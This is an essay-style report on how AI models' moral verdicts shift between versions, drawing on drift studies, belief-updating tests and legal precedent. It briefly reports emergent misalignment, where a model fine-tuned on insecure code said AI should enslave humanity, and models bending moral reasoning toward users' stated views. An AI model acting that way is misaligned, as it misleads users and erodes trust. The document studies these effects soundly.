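A developer that saves copies of a model during training can test them to find out when a verdict changed. In *Value Drifts*, which also uses "drift" for any shift, researchers trained four open models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the saved copies 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

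The researchers measured how much the average probability of a stance changed between the start and end of a training stage, and how early in the stage it came close to its highest or lowest point. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of that rise came within the first 9 percent of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, hardly became more neutral, but its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

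The shifts seem to come from the training data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Developers normally use both collections to teach a model to follow instructions, not to teach it what to think about immigration. The shifts count as drift in this report's sense because no reason that bears on immigration explains them.

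The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. They call the further changes minimal, although one training method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the generally small effect to the standard pairs, in which the two answers usually differ in style but take much the same position. To test this, they made 9,453 pairs in which the answers took opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, a popular method called direct preference optimization raised support on the issue by 0.53, while an older method that penalises departures from the starting model left it unchanged. A developer therefore can't rule out a training stage as the cause of a change just because that stage usually has little effect.

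The cause can also be training that has nothing to do with morality. In work published in 2026, which Kaplan summarises, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including the claim that AI should enslave humanity, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on the same code had little effect when it was presented as educational, so the code alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant gave people unsafe code for no good reason.

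Emergent misalignment after training on flawed code is a clear case of drift, because a flaw in a program is no reason to change one's view of what people owe each other. It can be hard to detect. In a study of nine open models, 0.07 percent of answers were misaligned before this training and 0.68 percent were after it. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 percent from 0.9 percent would take about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

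A developer can confirm a suspected cause by repeating the training without it. Kaplan's comparison with a model trained on correct medical advice shows why this is necessary. Training on correct advice alone shifted an internal measure of power-seeking but didn't make the model's behaviour worse. That shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content. Without the comparison, a researcher could have blamed harmful advice for changes that any fine-tuning would have caused.

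Outsiders can rarely run such experiments on commercial models, because they don't have the training data or the saved copies. Even a developer that found the cause would have to decide whether it was a good reason for the change. Suppose the July verdict came from adding letters by people with dementia who begged to stay at home. Whether someone calls the change learning or drift will depend on whether they think such letters reveal what a move is like for the patient or are a biased sample.

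### Whether the movement was predictable

Suppose the daughter is 60 percent confident that her promise binds her, and she knows that by Friday she will be 80 percent confident. If she expects to get there by learning something true, she has no reason to wait until Friday. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this thought into the reflection principle. For any claim A and any level of confidence r,

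P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

In words, if you suppose that your later confidence in A will be r, your confidence in A on that supposition should already be r. Taking the average over all the values your later confidence might have gives

E[p_later | what you know now] = p_now

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A rational person can expect to change her mind, but the possible rises and falls in her confidence, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out. Someone who is 90 percent confident can think she will probably become slightly more confident, as long as there is a small chance she will become much less confident.

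*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) describes the principle as one about learning and other favourable changes, so it doesn't apply to every change of mind. According to van Fraassen (1995), critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair his judgment. He had no reason to adopt in advance the opinions he would hold while listening. A user who learns that a developer is about to reward its model for flattery is in a similar position regarding the next version.

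The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test from the martingale property. They measure movement by adding up the squares of all the changes in a person's confidence p. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero when she is certain either way. For a rational person,

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

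To see why, take a single step from p to p′. The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

Since the expected value of p′ is p, the right-hand side is zero on average. The equality holds whatever evidence the person receives, even if the question is never settled. That is unusual among tests of judgment and makes this one attractive for moral questions.

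Suppose an adviser's confidence that the promise binds goes from 0.6 to 0.8, then to 0.5 and finally to 0.7. Then

movement = 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.17

reduction in uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.03

The adviser changed its mind a great deal and ended up only slightly more certain. A single path like this can suggest overreaction but can't prove it, because movement and the fall in uncertainty have to be equal only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance of two heads. If the first toss is heads and the second is tails, her estimate goes from 25 to 50 percent and then to zero. Her movement is 5/16, while her uncertainty falls by only 3/16, although she made no mistake. When the first toss is tails, her movement is only 1/16, and her average movement over all four outcomes is 3/16.

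A single path is suspicious only if its movement is very large. A rational person who starts at 0.6 has at most a 5 percent chance of a movement of 4.8 or more, and this path's movement is only 0.17. For their main test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 18 paths like this one. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes the procedure, which is to collect many sequences of beliefs, subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the movement in each, and test whether the average difference is zero.

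Too much movement in someone's beliefs, on average, suggests that she overreacts to new information or forgets what she knew before. Too little suggests that she underreacts or favours what she already believes. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20 percent. A language model that failed by a similar margin would do no worse on this test than those forecasters.

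Researchers have begun to use such tests on language models. He and Shirado (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for predictable changes in a model's beliefs as it reasons. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) states a regression of this kind:

change in belief = β₁ × current belief + β₀ + error

For a rational agent, β₁ is zero. If it is positive, the model tends to become more confident in what it already believes, which both papers call entrenchment. If it is negative, the model overreacts. He and Shirado found that some models, including GPT-4o, and some reasoning techniques were more prone to entrenchment. On questions with known answers, their score also predicted how accurate a model was. That is encouraging, but nobody can run the same check on questions about promises.

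Noise is a serious problem for both tests. If a model reports its confidence with a random error, the error adds twice its variance to the movement at every step. A standard deviation of 0.1 would add 0.06 on average over three steps, more than a third of the movement in the example. The same noise makes β₁ negative. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* therefore warns that a perfectly rational agent can appear to overreact. Researchers would have to estimate the noise from repeated answers and correct for it. They would also have to ask for the model's confidence directly, because a model that answers "keep the promise" 70 percent of the time isn't necessarily 70 percent confident that this is right.

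The test of movement also can't detect any error in the next step when p is 0.5, where detection matters most, because the factor (2p − 1) is zero. An adviser that was evenly divided about the promise could become more confident after every conversation with the brother, and the test would never detect the error in its first step away from 0.5. An adviser that never changes its confidence passes automatically, as the bigoted doctor would, because movement and reduction in uncertainty are both zero.

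The test is also hard to apply to successive releases, because the martingale property concerns a single agent that starts with one set of beliefs and revises them in light of evidence. A new model may come from different pretraining text, in which case its confidence isn't its predecessor's confidence updated on new evidence. Four models that each reasoned perfectly from different starting points could produce the path 0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7. Testing more dilemmas wouldn't necessarily help, since a single change in values can change many verdicts at once.

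Treating the developer as the agent makes more sense, since the developer persists across releases and can learn between them. If each release were more lenient about broken promises than the last, outsiders could reasonably ask why the developer hadn't made the whole change at once. The reason might be harmless, such as a cautious policy of changing models in small steps. But a steady trend could also come from commercial pressure, which has nothing to do with whether promises are binding. A predictable trend is therefore a good reason to investigate the cause, but it isn't enough to show drift.

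### Comparing reasons with the names hidden

The remaining test is a blind comparison of the reasons the two versions give. Someone collects both versions' answers to the same dilemmas, removes the version names and dates, and shows the answers to readers in random order. Hiding the names matters because the developer's staff expect the new version to be better, and critics who liked the old one may expect the opposite.

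The instructions to the readers matter as much as the blinding. If readers only choose the answer they prefer, the test rewards charm, as the thumbs-up ratings did. A better task is to find a specific error that one answer makes and the other avoids, and to check whether someone defending the first answer could reasonably deny it. In the care-home case, without knowing which answer came from July, readers could notice that one considers a night carer and the other wrongly assumes that the danger can't be reduced.

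A developer could use language models as the readers, which would cost less than using people, but the order in which a model reads considerations can affect its judgment. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and two universities, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-pro. Each conversation contained at least one consideration for an action and one against it. Reversing their order changed the model's judgment in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. A model that compares two versions' reasons could be just as sensitive to which it reads first, so it should see every pair in both orders.

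The study also casts doubt on the reasons the test would compare. When the simulated user stated a view, the models' judgments moved towards it by up to 6.5 percent on average. Their justifications changed too, a pattern Tennant and colleagues call moral deliberative sycophancy. A model might therefore give excellent reasons for keeping the promise only because the user seemed to want to keep it.

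One can reduce this problem by asking each version about the same case in three conversations, one with a user who favours keeping the promise, one with a user who favours breaking it, and one with a user who expresses no view. Reasons that appear in all three are more likely to reflect how the model approaches the case. The researchers also added new facts, some relevant and some not, and the models mostly ignored the irrelevant ones, such as remarks about the weather. A version that changed its verdict when the night carer became unaffordable, but not when the user mentioned the rain, would be responding to reasons appropriately.

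Even a perfect comparison could end in a tie. If one version gives more weight to the father's fear and the other to his safety, and neither overlooks anything, blinded readers will probably disagree in the same way as the siblings.

### Modelling moral change over centuries

*ProgressGym*, a system built by Qiu and colleagues, covers a much longer period. They worried that AI models trained on present-day opinions would reinforce those opinions and slow moral progress. They used 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 to make two models for each of nine centuries. To compare the models' values, they used 5,104 questions and reduced the answers to a profile with 19 dimensions, such as how a model ranks one moral rule against another.

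The system tests a method of training AI on three tasks. In the first, the trained model has to keep up with human values as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to come close to the values of later centuries. In the third, the models that stand in for humans also learn from the AI's answers, and the score depends on how far those simulated humans then advance along the historical path.

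Qiu and colleagues compared methods that retrain a model on each century's preferences with methods that extend the recent trend and train the model on the projected result. A method that only followed current preferences had the best score on the second task, 31.7, while the best forecasting method scored 31.3. The researchers call these results exploratory and say their historical models reflect the values of their periods only to a limited extent. The texts are also almost entirely in English, so they trace the progress of only a small part of humanity.

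The idea behind the forecasting methods fits the reflection principle well. If a developer could foresee what people would believe after learning more, it should train its model to give those verdicts now. But the principle covers only changes that count as learning, and the historical record doesn't show which changes those are. People's values have changed over the centuries because they discovered facts and listened to those they had ignored, but also because of conquest and fashion. A method that extrapolates the whole trend would project the effects of conquest and fashion along with those of learning.

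So a forecast can't replace a judgment about which changes were improvements. If the texts showed people giving steadily less weight to promises between parents and children, the answer from a model that continued the trend would match the March verdict. But the brother could reply that people had been getting such promises wrong for two hundred years.

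## Legal precedent as a model for changing verdicts

Courts also have to decide whether to keep old answers when nobody can look up the right ones. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, judges follow stare decisis, the doctrine that courts should stand by their earlier decisions. Courts can still change their verdicts under this doctrine, but they should justify doing so. A developer whose model gives a new answer about the father's promise could borrow part of this practice, although the differences between an AI adviser and a court limit how much.

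### What a precedent requires

A lower court must follow the decisions of the courts above it and cannot overrule them. Most appeal courts must also follow their own past decisions, but can overrule one in certain circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the court must at least believe that the old decision was wrong, and usually needs a stronger reason, such as that the decision was plainly wrong. Successive versions of an AI assistant are most like an appeal court whose judges change.

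A common-law court must often follow a decision even if it thinks the decision was mistaken. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer writes, in a passage quoted in Edmundson's *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court* (2012), that a precedent counts because of its source and not its content. Outside the law, people seldom treat their own past decisions this way. Someone who doubts an earlier choice reconsiders it.

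Later courts have to follow a decision's holding, the ruling on a point of law that settled the case. The facts help show how broadly it applies. In one case, someone fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable even though the two had no contract. The holding could cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Lawyers have to read the court's reasoning to decide which. The scope of the March verdict in the care-home case is just as unclear. It could apply to promises to people with dementia, promises that have become dangerous to the person who received them, or all promises between parents and children.

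A later court can decline to follow a precedent without overruling it by distinguishing it, which means pointing to a relevant difference in the facts. Suppose a court has held that someone who receives trust property as a gift must return it if the trustee had no right to give it away. In a later case, the recipient has already used the property as security for a loan. The court may let her keep the property, as long as its new, narrower rule includes all the conditions of the old rule and would still give the same result in the first case.

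Suppose the March verdict set the rule that a promise never to move a parent to a care home gives way when the parent has dementia and is unsafe at home. A later version could distinguish the case of a family that had found a reliable night carer. But the brother described the same facts as his sister, so a later version could not distinguish his case. In legal terms, the July verdict overruled the March one.

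### Why follow a decision that may be wrong

Waldron (2012), in *Stare Decisis and the Rule of Law*, thinks the doctrine of precedent needs a proper justification because its drawbacks are obvious. If an earlier court made a mistake, people who ought to win later cases will lose them. Lawyers also spend much effort finding precedents and arguing about what they mean instead of discussing what would be just.

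Equal treatment is the most familiar justification for following precedent. If a court makes one person return a gift and lets the next person in the same position keep hers, the first can fairly complain. But no two cases are identical, and Schauer objects in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that "treat like cases alike" means almost nothing until someone specifies which similarities matter. Equality also doesn't explain why courts should repeat mistakes. If a court fined one woman for something legal, fining the next woman for it would treat them equally but wrong a second person.

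A more careful version of the argument starts from the fact that today's judges are often no more likely to be right than yesterday's. In those cases, following the old decision is as likely to give a correct result as deciding afresh, and it also treats people alike. The same reasoning applies to two versions of an AI model when nobody has evidence that the newer one is better. It stops applying once someone finds a specific error in the old verdict.

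A different kind of reason for courts to follow precedent is that people rely on the law being predictable. They sign contracts, write wills and buy houses assuming the law will stay roughly as it is, and they may suffer if a court changes it, even if the new rule is better.

Earlier decisions can also contain accumulated judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* mention that appeal judges are often more experienced than the judges below them, sit in larger groups and have more time to think. The legal scholar Emily Sherwin adds that consulting earlier cases broadens the perspective of judges, who would otherwise see only the dispute in front of them. These are good reasons to take a decision seriously, but not to follow it once it is known to be wrong.

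Waldron builds his own argument from the duties of the judge who makes the first decision. She should try to work out what existing law implies for the case and decide it on a general rule that would apply to other people too. Later judges share responsibility for that rule and would undermine her use of it if they ignored it. Waldron introduces what he calls constancy, the principle that judges should not overturn precedents lightly, only after these steps. He uses the term to mean stability in the law, which is a little broader than giving the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. He considers the whole case for stare decisis strong but not absolute.

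Waldron starts from a 1987 article by Schauer, who observed that precedent concerns the future as well as the past, because today's decision will be a precedent for tomorrow's judges. This gives judges a reason to be careful and to avoid any ruling they wouldn't want others to repeat. A developer might take similar care over a firm moral verdict if it expected to have to stand by the verdict or explain reversing it.

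### How courts justify a reversal

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, used to treat its own decisions as binding. On 26 July 1966, Lord Chancellor Gardiner (1966) announced that it would change this practice. He called precedent an "indispensable foundation" of the law but admitted that following it too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development. The judges would still normally follow their past decisions, but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". A newspaper report from the time, *Legal Precedent Rule Relaxed*, gives the example of a decision that reflected outdated conditions.

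Gardiner's test gives judges very little guidance by itself. Rose (2022), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, repeats the legal scholar David Feldman's remark that no court is likely to depart from a decision when it appears *wrong* to do so. The judges, mostly through Lord Reid, therefore worked out guidelines that they should use the power sparingly, and not where it would upset people's legitimate expectations. Supreme Court judges usually sit in panels of five, but Lord Reed explains that the court convenes a larger panel when someone asks it to depart from precedent, partly to reduce the risk that the result will depend on which judges are sitting.

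American courts have developed longer lists of considerations. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether to keep *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. The controlling opinion considered whether Roe's rule had proved unworkable, how much people had come to rely on it, whether developments in related areas of law had made it outdated, and whether the facts, or people's understanding of them, had changed. The Court kept Roe's central holding. The opinion also referred to a "promise of constancy, once given", a phrase Paulsen (2008) quotes in *Does the Supreme Court's Current Doctrine of Stare Decisis Require Adherence...*, an article on whether the Court is bound by its own rules about precedent. Participants in the study by Kreps and colleagues seemed to hear a leader's moral stance as a similar kind of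 commitment.

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court overruled both *Roe* and *Casey*, thirty years after *Casey* was decided. The majority criticised *Casey* for reaffirming *Roe* without first asking whether the Constitution contained the right to abortion. In its view, a court properly applying stare decisis has to assess how strong the old decision's grounds were. The majority named five factors in favour of overruling, in a passage reproduced by the Baptist and Reflector: the nature of the error, the quality of the reasoning, whether the rules were workable, their effect on other areas of law, and the absence of concrete reliance.

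Casey and Dobbs list overlapping factors but rank them differently. Casey gave most weight to what had happened since Roe, whereas Dobbs began with what was wrong with Roe when it was decided. Good Morning America's *After Roe ruling, is 'stare decisis' dead?* traces the emphasis in Dobbs to a 2018 opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, who also wrote the Dobbs majority opinion. It reports an analysis by Michael Gentithes, who found that poor reasoning had become an ever-present justification for trying to overturn a precedent. A judge who thinks a decision was wrong will nearly always think its reasoning was poor, so this factor adds little to simple disagreement.

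### An overruling that most people now approve of

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers, provided they were equal. The majority claimed that if Black people felt segregation marked them as inferior, that was only their own interpretation. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court unanimously rejected the doctrine of "separate but equal" in public schools. Almost everyone now regards the change as a moral improvement.

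Casey and Dobbs give different justifications for Brown's overruling of Plessy. Casey's controlling opinion stressed that the understanding of the facts had changed, because by 1954 it was clear that segregation did mark people as inferior. The Dobbs majority held that Plessy was already badly wrong on the day it was decided. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented in 1896, so the main objection to Plessy was on record from the start.

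Both accounts seem partly right, and the second matters for applying the doctrine to moral advice. If a court could overrule only on new evidence, the result in Brown would have depended on what evidence happened to build up after 1896. The Black passengers who had to sit in separate carriages already knew it was degrading. A rule for changing verdicts must therefore let an adviser reverse itself when it recognises that it failed to take seriously something it could have known all along. The adviser should still have to say what it failed to take seriously. The Court could do this in Brown because the claim it rejected was specific and false.

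### New reasons or new judges

Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (2022), dissenting in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, argued that neither the law nor the facts had changed in a way that justified overruling *Roe* and *Casey*. They said the Court's membership had changed instead. Three justices had joined since 2017, and all three voted to overrule. If a right can disappear because the judges have changed, the law seems to depend on the judges instead of constraining them. The Federalist Society's *"Stare Decisis" and the Separation of Power* makes the general point that deference to precedent reduces an individual judge's influence on the direction of the law.

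The majority's defenders can reply that it didn't need new reasons. Critics had attacked Roe's reasoning since 1973, and an argument doesn't become weaker because earlier judges rejected it. The majority also asked whether the dissenters would have kept Plessy until enough had changed. And since judges rarely reverse themselves on such questions, new appointments are one of the main ways courts correct old errors. Appointments had determined the make-up of the Court in 1973 and 1992 just as much.

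The two sides are partly answering different questions. New appointments can explain why the vote came out differently, but whether the new result was right depends on the arguments about the Constitution. Likewise, what caused an AI model's verdict to change is a separate question from how well reasons support the new verdict. The charge about membership is strong evidence about the cause, but it can't show by itself that Dobbs was wrong. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, much of the debate comes down to how bad one thinks Roe was to begin with.

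This is uncomfortable for anyone who hoped stare decisis would provide a neutral test. Hoyer (2026) describes a similar problem for formalists, who want judges to decide by neutral rules, because following precedent is such a rule but the criteria for abandoning a precedent leave much more to the judge. The doctrine can still put the burden of argument on those who want change. In *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement* (2013), Amy Coney Barrett, then a law professor, argued that those who want to reverse a precedent have to justify the reversal, and that a new majority needs more than the votes. She was later one of the three new justices who voted to overrule Roe, and people still disagree about whether the majority met that burden.

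Replacing a model is like replacing every judge on a court at once. If the only explanation for a new verdict is that the new version gives more weight to promises, then the dissenters' complaint, that the ruling changed only because the judges did, fully applies.

### Deciding new cases as if the old verdict were true

Courts also use precedents in cases that the old holding doesn't cover. In *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (2026), Capps argues that a judge should do this by treating the holding as true for the purpose of deciding the case and adjusting her other beliefs to fit. She doesn't have to believe the holding, but she asks what else she would believe if she did.

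His simplified example uses a real case, *Bivens* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that people can sue federal officers directly under the Fourth Amendment for unconstitutional searches. A hypothetical lower-court judge is waiting for that decision. Her own case is about whether people can sue under the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes. She doubts that either amendment allows such suits, but thinks that if one does, the other probably does too. The table shows how likely she considers each combination.

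| Fourth Amendment allows suits | Third Amendment allows suits | Before *Bivens* | After *Bivens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Yes | No | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| No | Yes | 0.05 | 0 |
| No | No | 0.80 | 0 |

*Bivens* rules out the last two rows. She keeps the ratio between the remaining two and scales them up so that they add to one:

P(Third | Fourth) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.67

Before *Bivens*, the judge's confidence that the Third Amendment allowed suits was 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so she would have dismissed the case. After *Bivens*, it is above one half and she should let the case go ahead, although *Bivens* never mentioned the Third Amendment. Later precedents can also lower her confidence. In 2022 the Court held that the First Amendment doesn't allow suits over retaliation for speech. When Capps adds that decision, with suitable starting figures, her confidence drops to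 0.20.

Capps considers a milder version in which a judge treats a holding as only probably true. With the same starting figures, her confidence about the Third Amendment would rise only to 0.408, and she would still dismiss the case. Capps prefers the stricter version because courts must follow a binding precedent within its scope whatever standard of proof applies.

The theory also explains how judges can disagree in good faith about how far a precedent reaches, since the result depends on what each believed beforehand. Two versions of an AI model could differ in the same way. Suppose both must accept that the daughter's promise gives way to her father's safety. A son then asks about his promise never to sell his mother's house, now that she needs the money for nursing. Before accepting the earlier verdict, the old version gives a probability of 0.30 that both promises give way and 0.10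 that only the daughter's does. The new version reverses these figures. After accepting the verdict, the old version gives a probability of 0.75 that the son may sell the house, and the new one gives 0.25. They would advise him differently even though both follow the precedent. A developer that preserved every recorded verdict therefore could not guarantee that advice in similar cases would stay the same.

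Capps's theory describes how to reason from an old verdict that one has decided to keep. As he points out, it does not cover when a court should overrule a precedent.

### Dworkin and the record as a whole

Capps borrows some of his vocabulary from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished a precedent's "enactment force", its effect on cases its ruling covers, from its "gravitational force", its influence on other cases. Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that best fit and justify the legal record as a whole, an ideal he called integrity. He compared judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of one book. Each has to add to the story and make it as good as it can be, while taking account of the earlier chapters.

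As a standard for AI advice, integrity would require a new verdict to fit a defensible set of principles that also explains most of the old verdicts. This is close to reflective equilibrium, except that the starting judgments include decisions other people made. The July verdict would fail if the model's advice to everyone else was still that serious danger overrides a promise. It might pass if other verdicts in the record already gave great weight to what people with dementia had wanted before their illness, and the March answer was the exception.

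Integrity has an advantage over a rule that protects each verdict separately, because judges can use it to identify an old verdict as a mistake by showing that it doesn't fit with the rest of the law. But the rest of the law may be wrong too, as it was in 1896, when much of American law fitted Plessy quite well.

### Using past cases to guide AI models

Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) that judging and AI alignment, the effort to make AI models act on human values, have the same structure. Judges find patterns in precedents and extend them to new cases, as models do with their training data when they answer new questions. Caputo calls a model's answer "a kind of holding". When the patterns allow several answers, judges turn to considerations such as justice or policy, and developers try to train models to do something similar.

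The comparison with legal precedent is helpful, but a judge can name the precedents she relies on, and a later court can overrule one of them by name. A model's training text isn't a set of rulings, and neither the model nor its developer can usually identify the passages behind a verdict about promises. The verdict may therefore change without anyone overruling an identifiable precedent.

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing record. Caputo cites two projects by University of Washington researchers with whom he has since worked. *Case Repositories* (2023), by K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues, proposes collecting questions people might put to an AI system, asking experts which features of them matter, varying those features, and having members of the public judge the resulting cases. *Case Law Grounding*, by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, compares decisions guided by past cases with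 decisions guided by written principles, for both people and language models.

Caputo connects the method with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people can often agree on the result of a case without agreeing on a theory that explains it. Two people might both judge that the daughter may move her father, one because his safety matters most and the other because he never foresaw such danger. Working from cases has a practical advantage here, because to agree on a written principle they would first have to settle that disagreement.

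But a collection of cases doesn't by itself produce stare decisis. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, by Schauer, distinguishes arguing by analogy, where someone chooses a past case because it seems helpful, from following a precedent that applies whether she likes it or not. A model that consults similar cases is arguing by analogy. It would follow precedent only if the developer adopted a rule about when the recorded judgments could change. Without such a rule, the developer could replace the whole collection between March and July.

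### How far the comparison holds

Precedent is a reasonable model for AI advice for several reasons. Many people bring an assistant similar problems, and some act on its advice. A change of verdict therefore affects a whole class of cases, as a court's ruling does. The developer controls such changes and outlasts any one version of the assistant, as a court outlasts its judges, so it can explain why the verdict changed.

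Courts and assistants differ most in the kind of authority they have. Precedents partly make the law what it is. If a court holds that manufacturers are liable, then within its jurisdiction they are liable because the court said so. An assistant's verdict can't make a promise binding. At most it is evidence about what the daughter owes her father, and she has no reason to keep relying on evidence she knows is misleading. So the strictest part of stare decisis, following decisions one believes to be wrong, should not apply to moral advice.

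When the law leaves a question open, a court's choice settles it for future cases. But if the daughter may either keep or break her promise, she still has both options after an assistant recommends one. A developer could still keep the recommendation the same to avoid confusion.

Courts also have power that an adviser lacks. The rule of law, as Waldron describes it, requires officials to exercise power within a framework of public rules instead of following their own preferences. A chatbot can't penalize the daughter for ignoring its advice, which weakens the case for constraining its verdicts. Some case remains, because a developer that changes one model can alter the advice millions of people receive.

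A model doesn't normally consult its earlier rulings. Even if it has a record of one user's past conversations, it has no list of the verdicts its predecessors gave other people. Users also can't appeal its answer, and there is no dissent. The brother can ask a different company's model, but that model has no authority to correct the first. Harlan's dissent in Plessy kept the opposing argument on record for the judges who decided Brown. The July version gave the brother one verdict, without the case for the other side that his sister had received in March.

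Finally, the argument from accumulated judgment is weak for AI models. A new judge brings her own experience to a question that others have considered, but models from one developer tend to share errors. A verdict that stays the same through five releases therefore hasn't had five independent reviews.

### A special reason for each reversal

In its simplest form, the weaker rule would be that a developer shouldn't release a version that reverses a recorded verdict unless the developer can give a reason for the reversal beyond the fact that the new version gives a different answer.

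The developer would first need a record of precedents. It could choose a few thousand cases that represent what people ask, put them to each version many times, and record the usual verdict and the general ground for it. The ground matters because, as with the ginger beer, a verdict alone doesn't show which other cases it covers. The developer can't treat every conversation as a precedent, since an assistant produces far too many and some contradict each other through random variation alone.

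Before each release, the developer would repeat the cases and look for changed verdicts. Because the wording is identical, the developer can't distinguish the old case by pointing to different facts, and has to either restore the old verdict or overrule it. The reasons that make a change an improvement, such as a new fact or an error in the old reasoning, would also justify overruling. Brown shows that the error need not have been discovered recently. Weighing safety and loyalty differently, without an argument for doing so, would not be enough.

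Cacioli's results suggest that an update can change hundreds of answers, but one reason can explain many changes. Similarly, courts overrule a rule rather than every decision that applied it. If a group of changes has no common explanation, that suggests drift.

The developer could also borrow the idea of an enlarged panel. If a moral verdict changes when the developer repeats the same training, as some image labels did in Yan and colleagues' study, the reversal depends on something close to chance, like a case whose outcome depends on which five judges were available. It would be reasonable to require the same reversal across several training runs, or at least across several wordings and reviewers with different outlooks. The developer could assign one reviewer to write the dissent.

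When nobody can find a reason to change a verdict, the old verdict stays, and the developer can train the new version to reproduce it. This presumption makes the rule workable for contested moral questions, which have no agreed answers to check against, but its main fault is that it also preserves errors nobody has noticed. The presumption should therefore be weak. Where the old verdict could lead to serious harm, a plausible reason should be enough to overrule it, even without proof.

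If careful reviewers can defend both verdicts, the developer could have the new version set out the considerations on each side instead of telling people that they must keep or must break such a promise. This is also a change, but the developer has a reason for it, since the model stated both answers with more certainty than was justified.

If developers had to justify every reversal, they might train their models to avoid firm verdicts. Each developer would also be judging its own reasons. Publishing those reasons would help, though the Supreme Court's published reasons in Dobbs didn't persuade the dissenters.

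### What people who acted on the old verdict are owed

When a court overrules a precedent, the new ruling normally applies to the past as well, as if the law had always been that way. Someone who arranged her affairs under the old rule can lose as a result, which is why Gardiner mentioned contracts, property settlements and taxes in particular. Courts sometimes compromise by admitting that an old decision was wrong but still applying it where people have relied on it. Capps suggests that *Bivens* may now be an example. Under such a compromise, lower courts must apply the old rule in that limited area and assume that it is false everywhere else.

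Suppose the daughter moved her father in April because of the March verdict, and the developer later finds a good reason to overrule it. Her reliance on the verdict gives the developer no reason to keep giving other families advice it now believes is wrong. Those families shouldn't have to suffer for an old mistake. Likewise, Southern states had built entire school systems on segregation before Brown, but that was no reason to continue it. When the Court returned to the case in 1955, it let the change proceed "with all deliberate speed", and many districts used the phrase to delay for years. The delay harmed Black children, who had never benefited from the old rule.

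What the developer does owe her depends largely on whether she can still act. If her father's house is empty and he is unhappy in the home, learning about the reversal could change what she does next week. If the family has sold the house, the same news might only cause distress. Notifying users therefore matters most when their decisions are recent and reversible. Finding the people affected would be hard, because the developer would have to search private conversations, and most users wouldn't want that. The developer could more easily tell a user who returns to the subject, provided the new version has access to the earlier conversation.

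If she asks the assistant again, the move has already happened, so even a version that thinks the promise should have been kept in March could reasonably advise her to leave her father where he is. The developer also owes her a fair account of the past. If the reversal rests on research that came out in June, she did nothing wrong by following the best evidence in March. If the old verdict rested on an error by the developer, the assistant should tell her so and not imply that she was careless. She still bears some responsibility, since the decision was hers and she could have asked her father's doctor or her brother. But the more firmly the assistant told her what she must do, the weaker the developer's excuse that it was only offering advice.

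## Version pinning and change under an unchanged name

The developer in the care-home case could have left the March version running. The daughter could then have gone back to it, and her brother could have compared it with the new one. Companies that build products on a model can already keep using an older version by pinning a snapshot. Most people who ask for moral advice can't, and even a pinned snapshot doesn't always give the same answers from week to week.

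### How pinning works

A program that uses a model sends the model's name to the developer's servers with each request. If the programmer writes "gpt-4o", an alias, OpenAI decides which snapshot handles the request. If she writes "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", she gets the snapshot of 6 August 2024 for as long as OpenAI offers it. Each reply includes the name of the version that produced it, so she can check. Once OpenAI retires the snapshot, requests under that name fail, and she has to choose another model, test it and change the name in her program.

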